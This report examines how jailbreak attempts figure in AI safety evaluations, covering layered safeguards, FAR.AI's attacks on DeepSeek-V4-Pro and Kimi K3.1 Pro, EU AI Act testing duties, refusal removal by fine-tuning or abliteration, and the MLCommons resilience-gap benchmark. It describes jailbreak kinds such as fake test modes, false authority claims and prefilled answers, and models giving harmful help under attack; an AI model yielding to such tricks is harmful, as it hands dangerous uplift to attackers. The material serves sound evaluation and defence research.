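# Jailbreak attempts in AI safety evaluations and what they show about deployment risk

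## What a jailbreak attempt adds to a safety evaluation

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, the measures a developer takes to prevent misuse. Developers worry most about a small set of requests, such as how to make a chemical weapon or break into a computer network, where one good answer to the wrong person could do serious damage. Before releasing a new model, they run safety evaluations to test what harm it could do and how readily it would do it. Only some of these evaluations include jailbreak attempts. Developers, government testers and outside researchers disagree about whether to include them, and about how well a successful attempt predicts deployment risk, the harm to expect once real users and attackers have access to the model.

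In a hypothetical case, a restaurant chain instructs its chatbot to keep the ingredients of its house sauce secret. When a customer asks what is in the sauce, the chatbot refuses to answer. The customer then asks for a shopping list to cook the whole dish at home, and the chatbot lists everything, including the sauce ingredients. The first question is a direct request, which makes no attempt to get past the model's safeguards. The request for a shopping list is a very mild jailbreak. It asks for the same information but no longer resembles the kind of question the chatbot refuses.

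### The safeguards in the way

A developer usually uses several safeguards together. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, read the requests or the answers and block the harmful ones. Monitoring is slower. Staff or software look for signs of misuse across many conversations, and the developer can then ban the account responsible.

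This stacking is usually called defence-in-depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes it as a way to limit the impact when any one safeguard fails. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reproduces a common picture of it, in which the layers are slices of Swiss cheese and the solid part of one slice covers a hole in the next.

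If refusal training and a classifier each stop 90% of harmful requests, only one request in a hundred gets past both, provided that their failures are independent. But an attacker searches for wording that gets past both, and can reuse it once it works.

The layers also fail in different ways. In the restaurant example, a classifier that reads outgoing answers would have caught the secret ingredient in the shopping list, however innocently the customer had phrased the request. Monitoring would have missed that first answer but might have flagged a customer who tried forty phrasings in an evening. So a jailbreak result means little unless we know which layers the tester faced. Attacking a bare model tests its refusal training, while attacking the finished product, with its classifiers running and an account the tester could lose, shows something closer to what a real attacker would find.

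### Three measurements that can disagree

AI testers use three kinds of test for dangerous knowledge. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when it does not refuse. A test with direct requests measures how often the model answers people who ask plainly. A safeguard evaluation measures how well the safeguards hold against someone trying to get past them. Its usual result is an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers when the tester uses a jailbreak. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models before and after release, treats safeguard evaluation as separate from capability evaluation in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*.

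One of these results can be reassuring while another is not. A weak model may answer every dangerous question and still help nobody, because its answers are wrong or too vague to use. Its capability score is reassuring despite its terrible refusal record, but only until the developer trains a stronger successor with the same poor safeguards.

A strong model may do the opposite and turn down nearly every direct request. That result describes how the model treats people who ask once and give up, which is a fair description of most users and a poor one of a determined attacker. The same model may answer a large share of the same requests under attack. (Testers who run both versions call the drop in safe responses the resilience gap.)

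A low attack success rate can also mislead, because the testers may have lacked time or skill. Even if they had enough of both, the rate doesn't measure how much harm the model could do without any safeguards, which only a capability evaluation can help assess. The safeguards could disappear if, for example, someone stole the model's parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model) and ran a copy without classifiers.

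### Jailbreaks as a tool and as a test

Testers use jailbreaks for two purposes that are easy to confuse. One is to measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. If a model declines half the questions in a chemistry test, its score reflects its refusals as well as its ability in chemistry, so the tester jailbreaks it to measure the ability. The other is to test the safeguards themselves, in which case the tester is studying the refusals.

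A jailbreak is a fairly poor way to measure a model's capability. It may work on some questions and fail on others, and it can also make the answers worse. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, notes in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that one common kind of jailbreak restricts the wording a model may use, and that this limits the model even when it complies. A tester who relies on such methods may conclude that the model knows less than it does.

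The better tool is a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training that a laboratory keeps for internal testing. It answers whatever the tester asks, so a wrong answer reflects missing knowledge or a badly designed test rather than the effects of refusal training. It also approximates what someone would have after stealing the model and removing its safeguards. Because a helpful-only version of a powerful model is dangerous to share, outside researchers generally have to use the public one. They can jailbreak it, or they can ask questions that are close to the dangerous subject but harmless enough for the model to answer.

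A helpful-only model cannot replace a jailbreak in the second role because it has no refusals to break. A laboratory that tests only this version learns how bad a failure of its safeguards would be, but not how likely one is.

### The proposal to report results before and after safeguards

In March 2025, FAR.AI argued in its position paper *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should publish both kinds of result. The paper uses "mitigation" for what this report calls safeguards. A pre-mitigation evaluation measures a model's dangerous capabilities before the developer applies any safeguards, and a post-mitigation evaluation checks whether the finished model refuses dangerous requests, including under attack. FAR.AI argued that policymakers need both to make sensible decisions about a model.

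Few companies at the time reported safety tests of their models both with and without safeguards. According to *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, OpenAI had done so for o1. Anthropic had reported tests on "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, but it did not define the term or give results for the finished models. Google had reported only on the finished Gemini 1.5. The developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change, had disclosed less. Meta said in one sentence that it had not detected meaningful uplift (the extra help a person gets from the model beyond their other tools). Alibaba published basic results for the finished Qwen-2.5, and DeepSeek published no safety evaluation of R1.

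To show how the two results could be used together, FAR.AI compared four models. It had no access to versions without safeguards, so it measured capability indirectly with WMDP-Chem, a set of questions that test potentially dangerous chemistry knowledge but are mild enough not to set off safety filters. It then rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone trying to build a chemical weapon and counted how often each model complied. All four models are now obsolete, and the scores are only of historical interest.

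| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered | FAR.AI's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | below 15% | Apparently safe to offer through a controlled interface, provided the parameters stay secure |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 50% | A serious concern; needs stronger safeguards |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | below 15% | Lower risk; may be safe with broader access |
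| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 45% | below 15% | Lower risk; may be safe with broader access |

OpenAI's o1 looks as worrying as GPT-4o on chemistry, but its refusal results are similar to those of Claude and Gemini. Together, the two columns show that o1 is a capable model whose safety depends on its safeguards. OpenAI therefore had to guard o1's parameters closely, while a leak of Gemini's would have mattered less.

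How the models are grouped depends on the thresholds chosen. FAR.AI set them at 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, and said that both figures were arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored five points below the knowledge threshold. A 50% threshold would have put it in the same group as o1 and changed the advice about broader access.

A larger gap is that FAR.AI describes no jailbreak in this comparison, although it wrote its requests as the kind an adversary might make. The compliance column therefore records answers to direct requests, and the table does not show whether o1's compliance would have stayed low under attack. FAR.AI itself recommends that companies report how robust their safeguards are against adversarial attacks.

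FAR.AI also wanted companies to disclose at least whether a model had crossed a dangerous-capability threshold fixed in advance, and preferably the raw scores. It wanted government institutes to have access to models without safeguards, under strict security, so that someone other than the developer could check the claims. However, attackers can use published raw scores to identify which models are worth the trouble of breaking. Disclosing only whether a model crossed the threshold, or showing the details only to a government, reduces that risk but also limits public scrutiny.

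### What EU law requires

The European Union legally requires adversarial testing of the most advanced models. Article 55 of the AI Act, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those at the frontier whose failures could cause large-scale harm. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model", to identify and reduce those risks. *Recital 114*, on the European Commission's website, adds that providers should do this particularly before first putting a model on the market, using internal or independent external testers as appropriate.

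The code of practice that accompanies the Act covers jailbreaks, though Article 55 itself does not mention them. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and gives jailbreaking as an example of such pressure. Companies that sign the code must test how well their safeguards work under that pressure, and the more their case for release relies on those safeguards, the deeper the testing must be. A company that considers its model too weak to be dangerous therefore has to do less jailbreak testing than one that considers its model dangerous but well guarded.

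The code also covers capability. Evaluation teams must have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. They also need enough staff and engineering support to find refusals that might make the model look less capable than it is. Before release, the company must send the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, a report comparing the risks with safeguards in place to the risks with the model "fully elicited", or pushed to show all it can do. This is close to what FAR.AI asked for, except that the full report goes to a regulator and the public gets at most a summary.

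Signing is voluntary, and a provider can show compliance in other ways. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI for the safety and security chapter only. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, the open-weight developers that FAR.AI had criticised, are not on the list. Article 55 still binds any of them that places a qualifying model on the EU market.

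The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has been able to enforce it only since 2 August 2026 (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The AI Office can now demand information and access to a model, require a provider to reduce risks, fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and have a model restricted or withdrawn. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with providers as the first choice and these powers as a fallback.

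The office has begun to use the milder ones. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The EU has postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, but the delay does not affect Article 55.

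### What remains in dispute

The law requires providers of these models to test them with attacks, but leaves open what a successful attack proves. The people who run such tests and the people who rely on them disagree about three questions.

Testing without jailbreaks likely understates the risk from a model with dangerous knowledge, because the people one most wants to stop are the least likely to give up after a refusal. In 2025 three leading developers added stronger safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would help someone create a biological weapon. A developer in that position cannot tell from direct requests alone whether its safeguards are good enough. The argument for testing with jailbreaks is much weaker when a model fails the capability evaluation even with its refusals removed. If this helpful-only version cannot help,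 neither can a jailbroken one, so even a very high attack success rate adds little to the estimate of harm from the model.

Critics say that jailbreak testing both creates risk and exaggerates it. When a researcher publishes a working technique, people who want to misuse it can use it too. Testers also often count an answer as a success without knowing whether it would work in practice. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* describes an example from FAR.AI, which used an automated tool that rewrites harmful requests until a model answers them. The tool sometimes produced a request that was close to harmless, but the AI system grading the answers still gave the result a high score for harmfulness. Success counts may also ignore severity, with a universal jailbreak, one reusable technique that unlocks most harmful requests in a domain, counted the same as a far less serious narrow jailbreak that unlocks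 one specific behaviour and little else.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers and researchers have started using safeguard tests to estimate the remaining risk, considering how the safeguards work together as well as individually. Under the EU's code, a signatory may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable with a safety margin that allows for people circumventing the safeguards. A developer that has never tried to circumvent its own safeguards has little basis for deciding how large that margin should be.

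The weight the attack results deserve also depends on how the model is released. If the weights are open, users can remove the safeguards. FAR.AI compares such models with and without their safeguards, and reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that this "safety gap" is growing. For an open-weight release, the decision therefore has to rest mostly on the capability evaluation. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can offer a risky model to vetted customers first, add a classifier after a bad test result, or ban accounts that search for jailbreaks, so a jailbreak that works one month may not work the next.

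## Two models that refused direct requests and helped when attacked

In 2026, FAR.AI tested the safeguards of two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both refused almost every harmful request made directly, but answered almost every one when the testers used a jailbreak.

FAR.AI published the DeepSeek results in May. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, sent the model requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and other terrorist activities. They used DeepSeek's official API, the interface programmers use to access a model. The model refused every direct request. They then tried three jailbreaks.

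| General kind of jailbreak | Requests answered | Attacker's time | Text the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretending that the model is in an unrestricted test mode | 100% | About 15 minutes | The user's message |
| Falsely claiming special authority | 99.6% | About 45 minutes | The user's message and the system message (the standing instructions to the model) |
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it | 99.6% | About 150 minutes | The user's message, the system message and the start of the answer |

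These rates cover all the domains together. In individual domains they ranged from 98% to 100%.

The quickest attack was also the most successful. Somebody had made it for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared it on social media. FAR.AI reused it unchanged. Either DeepSeek had not tried to fix a publicly known weakness or its fix had failed. The same text worked for every kind of request, which makes it a universal jailbreak. After spending the fifteen minutes once, an attacker can send as many requests as they like.

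FAR.AI concludes that attackers with little skill could do this. The conclusion is convincing for the public jailbreak, which anyone can copy, but the times for the other two are harder to interpret because a professional tester probably works faster than a beginner.

Some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, but Struppek and colleagues report that the jailbroken model kept nearly all its usefulness on biology, chemistry and coding tasks. An attacker therefore gets something close to the full model, which is strong at hacking but behind the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found it comparable on cyber tasks to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier.

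The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and planned to publish its parameters by early November. On 9 November, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests. When they started the model's answer for it, using the same short text every time, it helped with up to 99.4% of requests, which is a maximum rather than an average. The attack worked for chemical, biological and cyber requests.

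In addition to using safeguards, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit what the model could reveal (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). This is a sensible response to jailbreaks, but the effect was modest. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without this removal and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

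### What a test with direct requests would have concluded

If an evaluator had sent each model a thousand such requests without trying a jailbreak, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have answered none and Kimi K3.1 Pro about three, at FAR.AI's rates. The evaluator would have ranked DeepSeek slightly ahead and praised the refusal training of both.

Under attack, DeepSeek would have answered at least 980 of the same thousand requests, and Kimi as many as 994. The evaluator's conclusion would still hold for most users, but it would be badly wrong about anyone willing to look for a jailbreak on social media.

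The evaluator could not have detected this weakness from the direct results either, because a model with excellent safeguards would also score close to zero on direct requests. These two models are about as strong a case as there could be for including jailbreaks in a safety evaluation.

### Kimi K3 helped without a jailbreak

A government test of Kimi K3, the model that Moonshot upgraded into K3.1 Pro, produced contrary evidence. UK AISI ran the test in July 2026 with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the American government. Their joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) or from attacking a simulated company network.

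The report mentions no jailbreak, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* likewise describes the model as helping with both kinds of task "without pushback". Kimi K3 attempted the work when testers asked directly, so they didn't need a jailbreak to show the problem.

Kimi K3 could do only a limited amount with this freedom. The exploit test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code they choose, while the most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure what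 they could do, so these scores don't measure how often those models refuse.

The same problem appeared in Kimi K3.1 Pro. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described tests on three new simulated networks. The model refused none of the tasks, and UK AISI needed no jailbreak or modification, according to Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026). This conflicts with FAR.AI's earlier finding that the model almost always refused direct requests, including requests for help with cyberattacks.

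The most likely explanation is that the two groups asked for different things. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a third Chinese open-weight model, shows how this can happen. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers wrote 30 cyber requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them. They also gave it ten exploit-development tasks, in which it could use software tools for up to 300 turns, and it refused none. CAISI suggests that the safeguards do not fully prevent the model from helping with hacking when a request is not openly malicious.

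So a low score on direct requests may only mean that the model refuses requests that sound criminal. An evaluator who wants to know whether it will help with hacking also has to give it hacking tasks. Adding jailbreaks to a list of criminal-sounding questions doesn't cover those tasks.

It is also less clear that the model should have refused. People who defend networks write exploits too, to find out which flaws matter, and a model that refused all such work would be of little use to them. But an attacker can take advantage of this by leaving out the reason for the request. That is much the same trick as the restaurant customer's shopping list, and it blurs the line between a direct request and a mild jailbreak.

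### The American evaluation of 2025

DeepSeek models before V4-Pro also had trouble with jailbreaks. In September 2025, CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

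R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives ranges of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek's models and 5 to 12% for the American ones with public jailbreaks. These numbers differ slightly from NIST's headline figures, but the gap between the two groups is about the same.

NIST's summary gives no rate for direct requests, so readers cannot tell how much of the 94% was due to the jailbreak. The summary was also not neutral, as it quotes the US commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". FAR.AI, a separate organisation, later tested V4-Pro and found much the same weakness, which makes the DeepSeek result easier to believe.

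### Why open weights change the question

After a successful attack, DeepSeek and Moonshot can strengthen the versions they host, but not the copies that other people have already downloaded. Struppek and colleagues point out that a jailbreak that works on a released copy will keep working indefinitely. The companies also cannot see what people ask downloaded copies, so monitoring and account bans do not apply there.

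Anyone who runs a copy of a model can also change the model itself. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) trained four models further on harmful answers, combined with a jailbreak. One was a smaller open-weight version of DeepSeek R1. The others were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that customers could train through a paid service. Before this training, the models refused almost every harmful request and scored at most 6% for harmfulness. Afterwards, all four scored above 80% and rarely refused.

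The researchers noted that a simple filter on the answers would have stopped their attack on the closed models. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers has no reason to install such a filter, so they end up with roughly a helpful-only model.

Another method, "abliteration", edits a model's parameters to remove its tendency to refuse. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a commentary in the American counterterrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*, discusses it as an obstacle to preventing terrorist misuse. CAISI did not test models altered this way, so it describes its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

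This matters more when a model does well on the jailbreak test. DeepSeek-V4-Pro already answers 98% or more of harmful requests under attack, so removing its safeguards could hardly raise the rate. Removing them could make a large difference for GLM-5.2, which CAISI found refused most malicious cyber requests even with the best of 30 public jailbreaks. That result is weak evidence that the model is safe to release, because someone with a copy could remove the refusals. Jailbreak tests of open-weight models are therefore much more informative when the model does badly.

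Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, about forty times as many as the version of R1 that Murphy and colleagues retrained, so few people have the hardware to retrain it. But only one person has to, because they can share the altered copy with everyone else. A short jailbreak that works through an ordinary API is still easier for most attackers, so it is worth testing for even when the safeguards can be removed.

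*Illusory Safety* argues that developers should assess the risk of any model that others can train as if it would help with every request to the best of its ability. This cautious rule could overstate the harm, since not everyone who wants to misuse a model will find an altered copy or manage to run it. But it is a better basis for an irreversible decision than a refusal rate that the developer cannot preserve.

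### How far to trust the results

FAR.AI's DeepSeek report does not state how many requests the testers sent, how they chose them or who graded the answers. A rate of 99.6% suggests at least a couple of hundred graded answers, because one failure in a hundred would bring it down to 99%. The choice of requests matters more, as the conflicting results for Kimi K3.1 Pro show. Requests that all sound criminal would make the model look more careful with direct requests than it is.

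Grading is a weakness of most such tests. Murphy and colleagues used an AI system to score the answers, and it gave one altered version of R1 more than 93% for harmfulness. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the model had stopped reasoning and the quality had dropped sharply. They reported a different version as their main result, after checking that its answers were usually detailed. CAISI also used AI graders. Its biology test measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct.

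Mistakes of this kind could not account for the DeepSeek result. Even if a fifth of the answers that FAR.AI counted as successes were worthless, the model would still have given useful help with almost 80% of the requests under attack, compared with none when the testers asked directly. The test does not show how many of those answers would work in practice. The model can still do chemistry exercises while jailbroken, which makes correct answers more likely, but this is weaker evidence than a specialist's check of instructions for a weapon would be.

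The results also depend on the interface. FAR.AI attacked V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own API, so any classifier running there failed to stop the attacks. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without extra safeguards, and warns that tests through a company's API could come out differently. Two of the three attacks on V4-Pro need more control than a typical chatbot gives its users, and so does the attack on Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company could block attacks like the one on Kimi K3.1 Pro by not letting customers write the start of an answer, but this wouldn't stop people who run their own copies, since they control all the text the model receives.

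Two models are a small sample and do not represent every developer's work. GLM-5.2 was moderately robust to public jailbreaks, though CAISI did not test it with jailbreaks designed for it. Among closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack that FAR.AI tried for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

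## A benchmark that asks the same questions with and without an attack

FAR.AI searched for a jailbreak that would defeat each model. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that develops AI benchmarks, measures how much less safe a model becomes when testers apply a fixed set of known jailbreaks. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method in a draft version. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reported the first full results in October 2026, from tests of eight open-weight models.

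Each model receives every harmful request plainly and in versions rewritten with a jailbreak. The underlying request, the model's settings and the grading stay the same, so a difference between the answers should come from the jailbreak. Many other tests report only one of the two conditions, and readers can't always tell which from the test's name. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, the original HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, applies 16 kinds of attack to them, while a Stanford leaderboard sends them to models directly.

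### From request to grade

MLCommons started with about 12,000 public practice prompts from its ordinary safety benchmark and ran them on 12 models. It kept the prompts that at least two models had answered unsafely, and ranked these by how many models had responded safely. Two reviewers then picked 24 short, clear requests for each of eleven hazards, 264 in total. Most models refuse such requests and some answer them, so there are refusals for a jailbreak to overcome. Because the prompts were chosen this way, the results don't show how often models answer harmful requests in general.

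MLCommons chose the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, with at most one per developer in each size class. The three smaller models were Google's Gemma 3N E4B, Liquid AI's LFM2-24B-A2B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The five larger ones were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Google's Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7.

The twelve attacks came from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. Each one fits in a single message. The tester cannot adapt it after a refusal, continue the conversation or change the model's standing instructions. MLCommons left one attack out of the results because of a grading problem, and it keeps the exact prompts secret.

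A group of AI models grades the answers. It first looks for a refusal and decodes any encoded answer. It then gives two scores from 0 to 2, one for "legitimization" (treating the harmful act as acceptable) and one for "enablement" (giving information that helps someone carry it out). For nine of the eleven hazards, a 2 on either scale makes the answer unsafe. For the other two, privacy and sexual content, only the enablement score counts. An answer that approves of a crime without giving practical help can count as unsafe, so the results do not measure uplift.

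### The resilience gap

The headline result is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = safe-response rate on direct requests − safe-response rate under attack

Across all the models, hazards and reported attacks, 88.92% of answers to direct requests were safe, compared with 81.35% under attack, a difference of 7.57 percentage points. The number of unsafe answers per thousand requests rises from about 111 to about 187.

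The gap between a model's safety rates with and without an attack means little unless both rates are also given. A model that answers every harmful request, attacked or not, has a gap of zero. A model that falls from 99% safe to 89% under attack has twice the gap of one that falls from 70% to 65%, but it is still much safer when attacked.

The benchmark's draft version found a gap of 19.8 points for text models. MLCommons warns against treating the drop to 7.57 as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and graders all changed between versions.

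The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged about zero for the overall average to be 7.57. This difference may not be due to size, because there are only three smaller models and they also differ from the larger ones in age and developer. MLCommons also chose its attack settings by testing them on three older models, including Qwen 2.5 7B, which also helped write the prompts for one attack. MLCommons accepts that Qwen's gap may be too high as a result.

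Small differences between models may also be due to chance. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that most jailbreak tests use only 100 to 500 requests. With 150 requests and a 50% success rate, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 58%. By similar arithmetic, a model that answers 11% of 264 requests unsafely has a margin of error of almost four points either way. This margin is larger than the 3.3-point gap for GPT-OSS 120B, although using the same requests in both conditions removes some of the uncertainty.

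### Differences between hazards and attacks

The gap varied widely between hazards.

| Hazard | Gap (percentage points) | Unsafe answers to direct requests | Unsafe answers under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85% | 20.45% |
| Sex-related crimes | 9.58 | 7.29% | 16.87% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 5.21% | 14.78% |
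| Intellectual property | 8.60 | 14.06% | 22.66% |
| Defamation | 8.29 | 11.46% | 19.74% |
| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Privacy | 2.89 | 17.71% | 20.60% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06% | 16.05% |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31% | 17.67% |
| All hazards | 7.57 | 11.08% | 18.65% |

With direct requests, the failure rate for sexual content is thirteen times the rate for violent crime. Under attack, the two rates are almost equal, and the rates for all eleven hazards are within eight points of each other. MLCommons explains that jailbreaks can remove more refusals for the hazards that models normally refuse most often.

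The results for indiscriminate weapons are a good reason to include jailbreaks. The eight models gave only 7 unsafe answers to 192 direct requests about these weapons, so without attacks this hazard would have ranked among the least worrying. Under attack, the rate of unsafe answers was almost five times as high.

The kind of attack mattered even more. Role-play and ready-made templates produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time on average, and attacks that ask for the answer in a particular structure did so 32.8% of the time. Encoded text, direct commands to ignore the rules and small changes to the wording each had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, barely above the 11.08% for requests with no attack.

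### Models that were safer under attack

Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers when MLCommons attacked them. MLCommons suggests several causes but cannot yet tell them apart.

Developers can train a model to refuse any prompt that looks like a known jailbreak, whatever the request inside it. Such a model might answer a borderline question about sexual content when asked plainly, but refuse the same question in a familiar jailbreak template.

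A model may also misunderstand the altered request and give a confused but harmless reply, which the graders count as safe. Earlier research found that cipher attacks work only on models capable enough to read the cipher. This explanation fits small models better than large ones, but all three negative gaps belong to large models, which makes it more likely that they recognized the jailbreak.

Or the graders may have failed to understand the answer. If a model replies in code that the graders cannot decode, they may miss harmful content, and the model will only look safer under attack.

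MLCommons also lists genuine robustness as a possibility. It found a gap below zero for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but FAR.AI's results show that the model is not robust in general. In FAR.AI's tests, the model refused every direct request and answered almost every one under attack, which is a gap of almost 100 points by the same formula.

### Why the average is so low

The two results for DeepSeek can both be correct, because MLCommons averages over a fixed set of attacks, while FAR.AI reports the attacks that worked. A real attacker can try several jailbreaks and keep the best.

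Suppose a tester tries ten attacks on a model that refuses all direct requests. Nine attacks fail completely and the tenth works on 90% of requests. The average attack success rate is 9%, so the resilience gap is 9 points and the model looks fairly resilient. But an attacker who finds the tenth attack gets answers to 90% of their requests. If the tester adds ten more attacks that all fail, the average falls to 4.5%, but the tenth attack works as well as before.

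Averaging across attacks can even produce a negative gap for a model that is easy to break. If one of eleven attacks worked on every request and the model refused every request under the other ten, its unsafe rate under attack would be 9.1%, lower than this benchmark's average of 11.08% for direct requests. MLCommons does not publish each model's results for each kind of attack, so nobody outside it can check whether something like this happened with DeepSeek.

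The difference between average and best is just as large in real data. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested 36 versions of one attack that hides the request in a code, using 100 harmful requests on three small open-weight models.

| Model | Average version | Best version | Requests that at least one version unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 15.94% | 81% | 100% |
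| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.08% | 52% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.69% | 17% | 43% |

For Mistral-7B, the best version of the attack worked five times as often as the average one. Different versions also unlocked different requests, so an attacker who tried all 36 could get an answer to every request. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal want researchers to publish the best, average and combined success rates, because the best rate alone overstates how well the attack usually works and understates how many requests it can unlock.

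Which figure matters depends on the attacker. Someone who wants help with a long project needs one jailbreak that keeps working, so the figure for the best version is the closest guide. The last column is more relevant for an attacker who needs only a single answer and can try them all. The average describes an attacker who picks a known jailbreak at random and tries it once, who is not the attacker developers worry about most.

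The average is still useful for comparing models and tracking progress, as long as the attacks stay the same. It also shows whether a defence works against many kinds of attack or only one. But it is not a reliable estimate of how often a determined attacker will succeed.

### How grading changes the score

Both the average and the best result depend on what the grader counts as a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models and graded the answers in three ways. One attack translated the request into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, 62.7% when a trained classifier graded the answers, and 2.7% when an AI model judged whether they were specific and convincing.

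Nguyen and colleagues then read 50 of the answers from one model. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English. The simple check counted these answers as successes because the model hadn't refused, even though they gave no help with the request. The same attack ranked first of the eight under two of the grading methods and last under the third.

More careful graders do better. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated graders with human labels. The best one splits each harmful request into smaller questions and scores them separately. On a set of 400 answers, it agreed with people 92.3% of the time and wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes. On a harder set with no outright refusals, a grader that gives a single overall verdict did much worse, and people judged more than a third of its "successes" to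 be failures.

MLCommons also splits the decision into parts, but its graders made more mistakes. It checked them against 859 answers labelled by people, most by one person. The graders passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe answers as unsafe. MLCommons had tuned them to miss few unsafe answers, which tends to cause more false alarms.

The second error rate, 37.9% of safe answers flagged as unsafe, must be lower in the main results, but its value there is unknown. At that rate, the graders would have reported 37.9% of answers as unsafe even if every answer were safe, but they reported only 18.65% under attack. The labelled answers were probably harder to grade than typical benchmark answers, many of which are plain refusals.

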